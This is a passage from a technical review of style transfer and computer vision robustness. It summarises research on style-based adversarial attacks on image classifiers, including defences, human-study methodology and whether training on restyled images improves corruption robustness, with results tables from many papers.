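| Training | Clean accuracy | Style attack | Colour attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
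| Ordinary | 92.1 | 100 | 62.2 | 99.6 |
| With PGD | 78.1 | 94.0 | 65.1 | 44.2 |
| With Bhattad's texture attack | 76.9 | 95.7 | 69.9 | 62.5 |
| With style attacks | 82.4 | 73.3 | 48.3 | 92.7 |

Training on style attacks helped against them, but nearly three-quarters still succeeded. A deeper network reduced this to 66.4%. The training helped less against the colour attack and did little against PGD. Training on PGD also did little against style attacks.

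The researchers call the experiment preliminary. They trained on style attacks for only 25 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the other methods, because each attack took hundreds of steps. It is unclear whether longer training would close the gap or whether style attacks are inherently harder to defend against.

The table also shows that two attacks based on appearance may have little in common. Training on Bhattad's texture attack reduced PGD's success rate by 37 points but the feature-space attack's by only 4. This fits the suspicion that the texture attack, which adjusts pixels directly, works partly like a pixel attack.

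Detection worked no better than training. One detector adds random noise to a picture and checks whether the network's internal responses shift in a suspicious way. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.6% of PGD attacks but only 0.04% of style attacks. On ImageNet, it caught 25.3% of style attacks but also flagged 19.2% of unaltered pictures.

Broader training looks more promising. In *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) used a version of Xu's attack on three ordinary classifiers, then tested other classifiers on the resulting images. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 easy ImageNet photographs. PGD had a limit of 4/255. DeepAugment and AugMix are training methods that alter the appearance of training images in many ways, and Noisy Student is the CNN trained with 300 million images.

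| Classifier | Unaltered | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, fast adversarial training | 66.9 | 35.7 | 28.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarial training with denoising | 80.3 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| Swin-L, a vision transformer | 99.1 | 0.0 | 61.8 |
| CNN, DeepAugment and AugMix | 96.1 | 0.0 | 63.2 |
| Noisy Student | 99.5 | 0.0 | 86.0 |

The networks trained against pixel attacks were the least accurate under the style attack, although part of that gap existed before the attack. Noisy Student got every PGD image wrong but kept 86% of its accuracy on the restyled ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that their restyled images are close to natural ones, since this model also did best on newly collected photographs.

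That interpretation calls for caution because the style images targeted other classifiers. An attack made for Noisy Student would probably lower its score a great deal, since the attacks in Xu's experiment succeeded every time against the ordinary networks they were made for. The results are encouraging for cases where the attacker has neither the classifier's weights nor a close copy of it, but they don't measure worst-case performance.

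### Camouflage on real objects

Small pixel changes tend to disappear when someone prints a picture and photographs it again, so an attack on a physical object needs large changes, which usually look suspicious. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used style transfer to make large changes look like stains, snow, rust-like discolouration or a logo.

The method adds a smoothness loss, which discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and an adversarial loss, which pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer, to the usual style and content losses. A mask confines the change to one region. To prepare for real conditions, the method also rotates, resizes and recolours the picture and places it on random backgrounds during optimisation.

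Duan and colleagues printed the patterns and photographed them from various angles and distances. In one example, stains on a street sign caused a classifier to label it "barbershop". These results show that such attacks are possible, but the physical examples are selected successes, so they don't show how often an attempt would work.

For the digital versions, 130 people judged whether individual pictures looked natural. They accepted as natural 80.7% of the camouflaged pictures, 77.3% of PGD pictures with a limit of 16/255, and 19.0% of pictures with a conspicuous adversarial patch. The study reports no score for unaltered photographs, so 80.7% might be close to the best possible result or well below it.

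### Restyling as a step in a pixel attack

An attacker who can't access a classifier's weights can attack a substitute and hope that the same image fools the real target. Such attacks often fail because they exploit peculiarities of the substitute. Ge, Liu and colleagues addressed this in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2023) by restyling the image during the search. In each round, their method makes 20 restyled copies, blends each equally with the original photograph, adds noise, and averages the gradients to change the original by a small step. The final image stays within 16/255 of the photograph and has no visible new style.

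Attacks made on Inception-v3 fooled a related network, Inception-v4, 90.8% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the best earlier method. Most of the benefit came from weakening the restyling. The rate was 49.7% with noise alone, and adding restyled copies raised it only to 57.8%. Retraining the style network so that classifiers could still recognise its output raised it to 71.9%, and blending in the original photograph raised it to 90.8%.

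Ge and colleagues' explanation is that full restyling often stops classifiers from assigning the correct label. Six classifiers averaged 91% accuracy on the original photographs, 31% on the fully restyled copies and 82% on the blended copies. If the substitute already misclassifies a restyled copy, its gradient is a poor guide to what would make it fail on the original.

Recent work on transfer has largely moved from style statistics to generative models. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for attacks in the compressed internal code from which such a model produces a picture. It gives two reasons for not changing pixels directly: pixel attacks transfer poorly from CNNs to vision transformers, and resizing or cropping can undo them. *IDATA* (2026), which uses a diffusion model, argues that pixel limits prevent attackers from changing a picture's meaningful features. These methods can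 change much more than surface appearance, so it is harder to be sure that the label still applies.

### What keeps the true label unchanged?

Without a tight limit on pixel changes to keep the original label correct, an attacker can easily cheat by turning a cat into something else. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) points out that even an "unrestricted" attack must preserve the meaning of the original image.

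Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, turn this into a definition. It starts from a photograph with a single correct label that the classifier gets right. The altered version counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- People most often give it the same label as the original.
- The classifier gives a different label.
- People's average rating of how modified it looks differs from that of real images by no more than a set tolerance.

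A robustness test needs only the first two conditions. The third matters for an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but an obviously repainted cat is still a cat. Conversely, a dog with a different coat may look real but belong to another breed.

Most human studies of these attacks have tested the third condition. Xu and colleagues showed people an original image and its attacked version side by side for three seconds and asked which was realistic. People chose the attacked image 41.9% of the time. For Bhattad's texture attack, the figure was 43.3%. Both teams took these results as a sign that people could hardly tell the images apart, but if people couldn't tell them apart at all, the figure would be 50%. If people guess whenever they see no difference, 41.9% means that they spotted the attack in about 16% of comparisons (1 − 2 × 0.419). More importantly, neither team asked people what the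 picture showed.

Fazlija and colleagues also criticise such studies on statistical grounds. A study can fail to find a difference that exists, so they require it to show that the average ratings are within 0.2 of each other on a scale from −2 to 2. They collected ratings from 346 people for six attacks, three based on colour and three on diffusion models, and all six failed this test. The six included Bhattad's colour attack but not the texture attack or Xu's attack. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which may have forced larger and more visible changes than an ordinary network would.

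Limiting the style parameters, as Xu and colleagues did, takes less work than asking people about every image. It also applies the same limit to every classifier, so their scores are comparable. But the limit applies to statistics in VGG-19, which don't separate style cleanly from content. Xu and colleagues observed that deeper encoders changed outlines and textures as well as colours, and that a channel's spread tended to carry object shape. The choice of limit is also somewhat arbitrary. They allowed a factor of 1.5 or 2, while Liu and colleagues went up to 3.5.

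Liu and colleagues instead look for the smallest change that works for each photograph. They raise the limit on the change in up to five stages and stop when a separate group of classifiers gives the true class a low enough probability. This search raised the share of images that fooled an unseen classifier from 51.3% to 58.3% when used with the most effective version of the style attack, though the average change became slightly larger by their own measure.

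Another problem with a minimum-change search is that its stopping point depends on the classifiers. If they were as good as people, the search would continue until the picture really showed something else. The better the classifiers, the less the method ensures that the original label still fits, so it still needs a human-checked upper limit on the change.

A 2021 contest that Liu and colleagues entered came closer to testing whether altered images still fit their original labels. Human referees gave an image no points if its meaning had changed, and otherwise scored its quality from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues placed first among 1,559 teams. The rules allowed any change to an image, but they used a version of their method that limited changes to the pixels.

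The most defensible way to use a style attack as a robustness test is to set a fixed limit on the style parameters and show a sample of the attacked images to people who haven't seen the originals. They should name the object in each image, rather than judge whether the picture looks real, and also name the objects in unstyled reconstructions. If they name the object correctly less often in the attacked images, the attack has removed or changed information that people need too, and the classifier's errors on those images are weak evidence that it isn't robust.

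## Does training on restyled images improve robustness, and is shape the reason?

Networks can also be trained on restyled images, where texture no longer predicts the class and they have to learn to use something else. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet alone, and its shape bias on cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. They then tested whether this network, and two others trained on both restyled images and ordinary photographs, were also more robust.

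### The first training results

One of their tests was ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five strengths. For each kind of damage, a network's corruption error is its error rate divided by AlexNet's, times 100, so lower is better. If AlexNet gets 80% of the foggy pictures wrong and another network gets 60% wrong, the second network's corruption error for fog is 75. The overall corruption error is the average over all 15 kinds.

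Another test was object detection on Pascal VOC, in which a network has to draw a box around each object and name it. Here a higher score is better.

| Training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet top-1 (%) | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 22 | 76.13 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Restyled images only | 81 | 60.18 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 37 (Kim and colleagues) | 74.59 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
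| Both, then photographs only | – | 76.72 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on both photographs and restyled images lowered the corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, although the network had never seen these corruptions. The network improved on 13 of the 15 corruption types. Further training on photographs alone gave the best ImageNet accuracy and the best detection score, but it undid more than half the improvement in corruption error.

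A network trained only on restyled images lost 16 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and did worse under three of the four kinds of blur. Its corruption error for out-of-focus pictures rose from 74.7 to 88.8. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this happened because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come to rely on sharp edges. Its lower accuracy on undamaged photographs also explains some of the errors. Brightening a photograph does little damage, but the corruption error for brightness rose from 56.6 to 79.0, mostly because the network already misclassified 40% of photographs before they were brightened.

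Some of the improvement from mixed training may come from longer training rather than from the restyled images. All the networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the last one in the table had far more training than the first. A network given the same amount of extra training on photographs alone would have been a better comparison, especially for judging the 0.6-point gain in ImageNet accuracy.

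Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to shape. They argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture but leave an object's shape relatively stable. The idea still guides research. For example, *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) tries to improve corruption robustness by making networks rely more on shape.

However, the paper's table fits the explanation poorly. The network trained only on restyled images had by far the strongest known shape bias, but its corruption error and detection score were no better than the ordinary network's. The network with a shape bias of only 37% was much more robust. The first network's lower accuracy on photographs may have hidden some benefit of shape, so a fair test needs networks that are equally accurate on undamaged images.

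### Separating shape from variety

Restyling makes texture unreliable and the training images more varied. The added variety could improve robustness by itself, whatever features the network learns. *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) used training images designed to separate these two explanations.

They used ResNet-18 and 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 25,784 training photographs. An edge-detection network turned each photograph into an edge map, a white-on-black drawing of its main contours that preserves shape and contains almost no texture. They also restyled the edge maps with paintings and blended the results half and half with the original photographs.

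One network trained only on ordinary photographs. Each of the others trained first on altered images and then on altered images together with photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on uncorrupted photographs, so differences in starting accuracy can't explain the differences in accuracy on corrupted ones.

The table shows the number of shape and texture answers on the 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belonged to the 20 classes. Shape bias is calculated from these counts. The last column gives average accuracy over ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, so here higher is better.

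| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.69 |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.64 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.01 |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.81 |
| Edge maps, then restyled photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.55 |
| Restyled edge maps over photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 78.96 |

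Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly less accurate under corruption. Restyling the edge maps added 10 points of corruption accuracy. Blending the restyled edge maps with photographs added another 7 points, even though shape answers fell from 55 to 22. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety in style produces the robustness, provided the images still look somewhat like photographs, and that stronger shape bias is mostly a by-product.

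Their ranking of the networks by shape bias depends on the measure. They counted shape answers, which puts the edge-map network above the one trained on restyled photographs. The usual ratio, shape answers divided by shape and texture answers combined, reverses the order because the network trained on restyled photographs almost never chose texture. A second test supports their ranking. When they disrupted shape by shuffling the pieces of a 4-by-4 grid, accuracy was 28% for the edge-map network, 36% for the network trained on restyled photographs, and 42% for the one trained on ordinary photographs.

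The main conclusion holds under either measure. Edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% without improving robustness, and the most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias in the table.

Results from twenty classes and one small network are a narrow basis for a general claim, so the researchers repeated parts of the experiment with other networks. Each cell below gives corruption accuracy in percent and, in brackets, how many of 400 cue-conflict images the network classified by shape.

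| Network | Photographs | Restyled photographs | Edge maps | Restyled edge maps over photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, different normalisation | 57.8 (58) | 72.9 (151) | 50.8 (128) | 72.0 (91) |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0 (65) | 78.2 (141) | 52.2 (164) | 78.1 (102) |
| DenseNet121 | 62.7 (55) | 80.3 (154) | 60.2 (167) | 79.0 (118) |
| MobileNetV2 | 56.5 (90) | 72.2 (189) | 56.0 (160) | 70.0 (138) |

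In all four networks, training on edge maps greatly increased the number of shape answers and slightly reduced corruption accuracy. Training on the blended images no longer gave higher corruption accuracy than training on restyled photographs, though it came close with many fewer shape answers. In two of the networks, training on edge maps produced fewer shape answers than training on restyled photographs, so those two are weaker evidence that a more shape-biased network can be less robust.

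Mummadi and colleagues compared only three training conditions on 200 classes and did not repeat the experiment on all 1,000 classes. Accuracy on corrupted images was 35.8% with ordinary training, 52.4% with restyled photographs, and 47.7% with edge maps followed by restyled photographs, even though the last condition produced the most shape answers.

These experiments are strong evidence that making a network classify images by shape is not enough to make it robust, but weaker evidence that shape plays no part. An edge map consists of thin, high-contrast lines, so a network trained on edge maps may learn to depend on exact contours, which noise and blur easily damage. A person can recognise a blurred cat by its general outline, which is a different use of shape.

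But tests by Wen and colleagues and in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* suggest that training on restyled images does little to teach that kind of shape recognition, so shape recognition of that kind is unlikely to explain the gain in robustness. A shift from texture to distinctive local parts could still contribute.

### Retuning the normalisation layers

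Mummadi and colleagues also looked at how much a network has to change to become robust. Their networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature channel to a standard mean and spread, then multiply it by one learned number and add another. These learned numbers are a small part of the network, and most of what it has learned is in its filters.

The researchers took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze all its filters, and retrained only the normalisation layers on one kind of altered image. They then tested it on images altered in the same way. Accuracy is in percent.

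| Test images | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 43.0 | 77.3 |
| Frost | 66.6 | 81.0 |
| Pixelation | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Restyled images | 42.0 | 68.0 |

Retuning on restyled images also raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Mummadi and colleagues infer that an ordinary network already has features that survive noise, blur and restyling, but gives them too little weight. This inference agrees with what Hermann and colleagues found for shape.

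The method isn't a practical defence, because it trains on the corruption used in the test. It also doesn't prove that the original features were robust without retuning. Corruption and restyling both change the mean and spread of a network's channels, and retuning can correct these shifts directly. A network that recovers after this correction may have had useful features all along that needed different settings for each kind of damage. Large gains in robustness don't require the network to learn new shape filters.

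### Real artworks and new photographs

The ImageNet-C results all concern artificial damage. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested whether the gains extend to images that no one had altered for the test. They collected 30,000 pictures for ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures and toys. ImageNet's collectors had excluded most such pictures, so the images were new to a network trained only on ImageNet.

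The researchers compared restyling with two other ways of varying the training images. AugMix randomly combines simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing the number of colour levels. DeepAugment, introduced in the same paper, passes each photograph through a network that normally reconstructs or sharpens images, while randomly altering the network's weights and signals.

They also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry to begin with. The table gives error rates in percent except in the ImageNet-C column, which gives corruption error. Lower is better throughout.

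| Network and training | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Blurry photographs | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, with restyled images | 8.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 69.3 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 65.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 51.7 | 53.6 |
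| ResNet-152, ordinary | 6.8 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 69.3 |

Training on restyled images reduced the error on real artworks by 5.4 points, so the benefit isn't limited to images made with AdaIN. It also helped a little with real blur, but it raised the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes by one point.

Style transfer wasn't necessary for this gain, though. AugMix, which uses no paintings, did about as well on ImageNet-R, and so did a larger network. Both also improved accuracy on ordinary photographs. The AugMix result fits the view that variety in the training images matters more than artistic style. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as evidence that relying on texture harms robustness, because several of these methods distort texture. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, since methods that distort texture also make images more varied.

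The benefit disappeared when the change had little to do with surface appearance. In another test, the researchers trained networks to identify 20 types of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Adding restyled images to the training data raised the error rate from 27.2% to 29.9% on similar pictures and from 56.7% to 59.3% on shopfronts in France. French shopfronts differ from North American ones in architecture and design, and none of the tested methods helped much with them.

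Training on restyled images raised the average score from 55.1 to 57.1 on clothing photographs that differed from the training photographs in size, viewpoint or zoom. But it raised the score slightly more, from 77.6 to 80.2, on photographs similar to the training ones, so the networks became better at the task in general rather than more robust to the shift.

### Paintings compared with style transfer

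A restyled photograph keeps the viewpoint, lighting and composition of the original, whereas a painter chooses all three and often paints the main object in detail and the background loosely. Lin and colleagues compared restyled photographs and paintings as training data, and tested the networks only on classifying photographs.

The researchers used one dataset of seven kinds of object and another of ten materials, such as wood, fabric and glass. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs alone, on photographs and restyled copies, on photographs and real paintings, or on all three. The restyled copies in the table came from SACL, a method that trains a separate style-transfer model for each artist. The new photographs came from different collections than the training photographs. All figures are accuracy in percent.

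| Training | Materials, corrupted | Materials, new photographs | Objects, corrupted | Objects, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 54.73 | 41.33 | 76.16 | 82.57 |
| With restyled copies | 62.67 | 34.54 | 87.27 | 77.43 |
| With paintings | 57.92 | 43.92 | 79.65 | 85.43 |
| With both | 61.47 | 41.50 | 87.31 | 83.52 |

Training on restyled copies gave much larger gains on corrupted photographs than training on paintings did, but it lowered accuracy on new photographs in both datasets. AdaIN also lowered accuracy on new photographs. A method can therefore make a network more robust to corruption but worse at recognising ordinary photographs from another source.

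Lin and colleagues argue that the network adapts too closely to the viewpoints and lighting conditions in the photographs because it trains on each one twice, once in the photograph and once in its restyled copy. Paintings avoid this problem because they show different scenes. They also argue that painters direct the network's attention to the important parts of a scene. This is harder to establish because the paintings also added thousands of scenes to the training data, and the same number of new photographs might have helped just as much. When they kept the number of training images fixed, replacing half the photographs with paintings improved accuracy under corruption, but they reported no such comparison for new photographs.

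The test set of new object photographs is also small. It has 50 photographs for each of seven classes, so a five-point drop in accuracy amounts to about 18 pictures. The results on the two datasets agree, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Two of their other results are hard to explain by shape. Restyling raised accuracy under corruption by 8 points on the materials dataset, although people recognise wood or fabric largely by its surface. If restyling worked by replacing reliance on texture with reliance on shape, it should have helped little there. Line drawings contain shape and almost nothing else, but replacing half of the object photographs with sketches lowered accuracy under corruption from 76.2% to 73.9%. Replacing half with paintings raised it to 79.4%. The drop with sketches resembles what Mummadi and colleagues found with edge maps.

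Lin and colleagues also found that some of the robustness comes from faint, fine-grained patterns that a style-transfer network leaves in its output, rather than from visible style. When they filtered the finest detail out of the restyled pictures, the pictures looked the same at a glance, but the trained network's accuracy on noisy pictures of materials fell from 61.9% to 45.8%. Training on photographs alone gave 43.7%, so nearly nine-tenths of the gain against noise came from detail that people hardly notice. For pictures of objects, the share was a little over a third.

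The restyled images apparently worked partly like images with added noise. Filtering out the patterns left by restyling had almost no effect on the gains against blur, weather and digital damage, so these patterns explain only the resistance to noise. The researchers tested this with SACL, but AdaIN's decoder may leave different patterns.

### Do the gains survive a statistical comparison?

Most of the gains reported above are a few points, and accuracy on unfamiliar images can vary by that much when the same network is retrained. Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues measured this variation in *BiasBed* (2023). They compared ordinary training with seven methods meant to reduce reliance on texture, running each several times.

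Accuracy on a set of edge drawings also varied within a single training run. Ordinary ResNet-50s averaged 22.6% on the drawings when the researchers picked the stage of training that did best on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which is the fair procedure. The average rose to 32.6% when they picked the stage that did best on the drawings themselves, so an unfair choice can produce a 10-point gain without any new method.

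The figures below show accuracy in percent after training on Stylized-ImageNet alone with the fair procedure, along with the standard deviation between training runs.

| Test images | Photographs only | Restyled images only |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.8 ± 0.2 | 55.9 ± 0.5 |
| Sketches | 56.0 ± 1.0 | 70.2 ± 1.4 |
| Edge drawings | 22.6 ± 3.3 | 58.4 ± 3.1 |
| Silhouettes | 47.3 ± 2.4 | 46.9 ± 2.8 |
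| ImageNet-R | 22.8 ± 0.4 | 25.0 ± 0.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.0 ± 0.2 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong. The ImageNet-R accuracies are well below the 36.1% implied by Hendrycks and colleagues' error rate for an ordinary ResNet-50, so the two studies must have trained or scored their networks differently.

Kalischek and colleagues ranked all eight methods on each test set and checked whether their average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. Some pairs did, but none of the seven alternatives to ordinary training significantly outperformed it on the test sets that were truly new to them.

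The significance test behind that result uses only ranks, so a gain of 36 points on edge drawings can count for no more than a loss of 1 point on ImageNet-A. It also treats each test set as a single observation, and with so few test sets it can miss real differences. Kalischek and colleagues warn that a lack of significance doesn't show that two methods are equally good. The gains on sketches and edge drawings are far larger than the variation between runs, so they are almost certainly real. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that training on restyled images helps a classifier handle unfamiliar images in general.

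One of the seven methods, Debiased, labeled each restyled image for both its shape and its texture, so an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture counted as partly cat and partly elephant. This method scored 74.4% on ImageNet and 27.4% on ImageNet-R, both higher than training on restyled images alone. Its overall advantage over ordinary training wasn't statistically significant either, but its results suggest that a network can learn from restyled images without learning to ignore texture.

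### Several styles in one picture

A network that labels every pixel of a street scene may need texture to tell road from pavement, so heavy restyling could do more harm in segmentation than in classification. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Hamscher, Heinert and their co-workers tested this with a convolutional network and a transformer. They divided each picture into cells by choosing random points and assigning every pixel to the nearest one, then restyled each cell with a different painting. The cell borders did not follow the outlines of objects, so a single car could have several unrelated textures.

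The segmentation score for each class is the overlap between its predicted and true areas, divided by the area covered by either. The robustness score is the average segmentation score on damaged pictures as a percentage of the score on undamaged ones. It rose from 27.1% to 53.9% for the convolutional network with 16 cells per picture, and from 32.5% to 57.8% for the transformer with four.

These gains are somewhat overstated because they are measured relative to the score on undamaged pictures, which restyling lowered. This accounts for only part of them. Even if the convolutional network's score on undamaged pictures had fallen by a fifth, its average score on damaged ones would still have risen by about 60%. Restyling no more than half of the cells kept performance on undamaged street scenes close to normal and still improved robustness substantially.

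The researchers conclude that shape bias and robustness go together in networks trained on restyled images, but their results for the convolutional network fit this conclusion less well. With one style per picture, the network's shape bias rose by more than 30 points, but its robustness hardly changed. It became much more robust only when each picture contained several styles. This pattern fits an explanation based on variety of styles better than one based on shape, although the transformer did well with a single style.

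Networks trained on pictures smoothed to remove most of the texture but keep strong edges had the highest shape bias, partly because the shape measure used pictures smoothed in the same way. The convolutional network gained little robustness to image damage from this training, and the transformer gained a moderate amount. Under adversarial attack, both did worse than networks trained on the original pictures.

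### Restyling generated pictures

Recent work uses style transfer alongside other methods. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined it with images generated by a diffusion model. These images can provide almost unlimited training data, but their surfaces often look slightly unnatural, which limits their usefulness. The researchers reasoned that restyling would replace the flawed textures and leave well-formed objects.

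They used small pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, along with a million generated pictures. In each round of training, they mixed real and generated pictures in a fixed ratio and used AdaIN to restyle some of each, with styles from 1,000 paintings applied at varying strengths. The same picture could therefore appear in many styles during training, unlike in Stylized-ImageNet.

Restyling generated pictures improved training, even though it made them much worse by the usual measure of quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the feature statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower value means that they are more alike. For CIFAR-10, it rose from 2.5 with no restyling to 52.0 when every picture was restyled. On CIFAR-100, with 70% generated pictures, accuracy and robustness peaked when 40% to 50% of the generated pictures were restyled, although FID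 was then three to four times as high as without restyling. Restyling generated pictures also helped more than restyling real ones.

The complete method reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C. Siedel and colleagues report these as the best results so far on small-image corruption benchmarks. The results can't be credited to restyling alone, because the method also uses generated pictures and TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen simple alteration to each picture. Some other common alterations did not combine well with restyling.

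The researchers' reasoning again relies on shape. They expected the network to learn from the generated objects' outlines once restyling had replaced their textures. But the benefit of restyling only some of the pictures would also be expected if the network gained mainly from variety. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could replace the flawed textures with ones from real photographs of the same class. If robustness improved just as much, unnatural texture would have been the problem, and the network would not have had to give up texture to overcome it.

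## Do models that resist restyling generalise better?

Each training experiment compares a few networks. A broader approach is to test many existing models, however they were trained, and see whether those that resist restyling also do better on real pictures unlike their training data.

Resisting restyling can mean either high accuracy on restyled images or a strong shape bias on cue-conflict images. A model can have one without the other, so a finding about one measure doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Among the 48 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper compared, one with strong adversarial training had a shape bias of 72% but recognised only 40% of restyled images. Another, trained with a method meant to promote the use of shape, had a shape bias of 28% but recognised 64.5% of restyled images.

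### Controlling for ordinary accuracy

Models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on unusual pictures too. If a new training method raises accuracy on both, it may have improved the model overall without making it more robust.

Taori and colleagues deal with this by measuring effective robustness. They took 78 models with standard training and compared each one's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on a shifted test set. For ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the points lie almost exactly on a line. The line gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given ImageNet accuracy, and effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

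effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted test. But if ordinary models with A's standard accuracy typically score 68% on the shifted test, and those with B's score 79%, then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −3.

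The researchers fit the line to logits instead of percentages because a five-point gain means more near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% removes half of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth.

Effective robustness alone can be misleading, since a method can raise it while lowering accuracy on both standard and shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes. If A were a modified version of B, its relative robustness would be 75 − 76, or −1 point. A useful method should improve both measures.

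The ResNet-50s that Geirhos and colleagues trained on restyled images show why. The table combines effective robustness values from Taori and colleagues with accuracies from Gavrikov and Keuper.

| Training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.2 | 63.1 | −0.77 |
| Restyled images only | 60.2 | 48.6 | 1.40 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 62.4 | 0.55 |
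| Both, then photographs only | 76.7 | 64.7 | −0.04 |

The network trained only on restyled images has the highest effective robustness in the table, but its accuracy on the new photographs is 14.5 points lower than the ordinary network's. The last network gains 1.5 points on the new photographs, roughly what its higher ImageNet accuracy and some chance variation would produce. Other ResNet-50s with ordinary training had effective robustness between −0.56 and 0.31, so differences of about a point mean little.

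### Restyled accuracy among 204 models

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. Their synthetic tests included 38 kinds of corruption, four pixel-norm attacks and a restyled copy of the ImageNet test set.

Two of the seven natural shifts, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, contain new photographs, and ObjectNet shows objects in a wider variety of scenes. Two more consist of single video frames. Another two use the same videos but count a model as correct only if it gets every similar neighbouring frame right. The last, ImageNet-A, contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong.

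For each synthetic test, the researchers calculated every model's effective robustness and correlated it with effective robustness on each natural shift. They left out the standard models, which define the line. A correlation of 1 would mean that one kind of robustness predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it doesn't predict the other at all.

| Natural shift | Restyled images | Corruptions, average | Pixel-norm attacks, average |
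|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Neighbouring frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Robustness to restyled images predicts robustness to new photographs a little better than robustness to the average corruption does, but it is a worse predictor of robustness on video frames. The highest correlation in the first column, 0.44, accounts for only 19% of the variation between models, and the share for ImageNetV2 is 10%. Style transfer therefore fits the general finding that synthetic robustness is at most a weak guide to natural robustness.

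The ImageNetV2 correlation may be low partly because the models differ so little in effective robustness on that dataset. Nearly all of them score between −1.4 and 2.1 points, and ordinary ResNet-50s alone differ by about a point. Few methods available in 2020 made much difference to accuracy on new photographs, so it would have been hard for any test to identify the ones that did.

Training on a type of image change may not improve robustness on another dataset, even when robustness to that change is a good predictor of it. Effective robustness to brightened images had a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but a network trained on brightened images gained essentially nothing on ImageNetV2.

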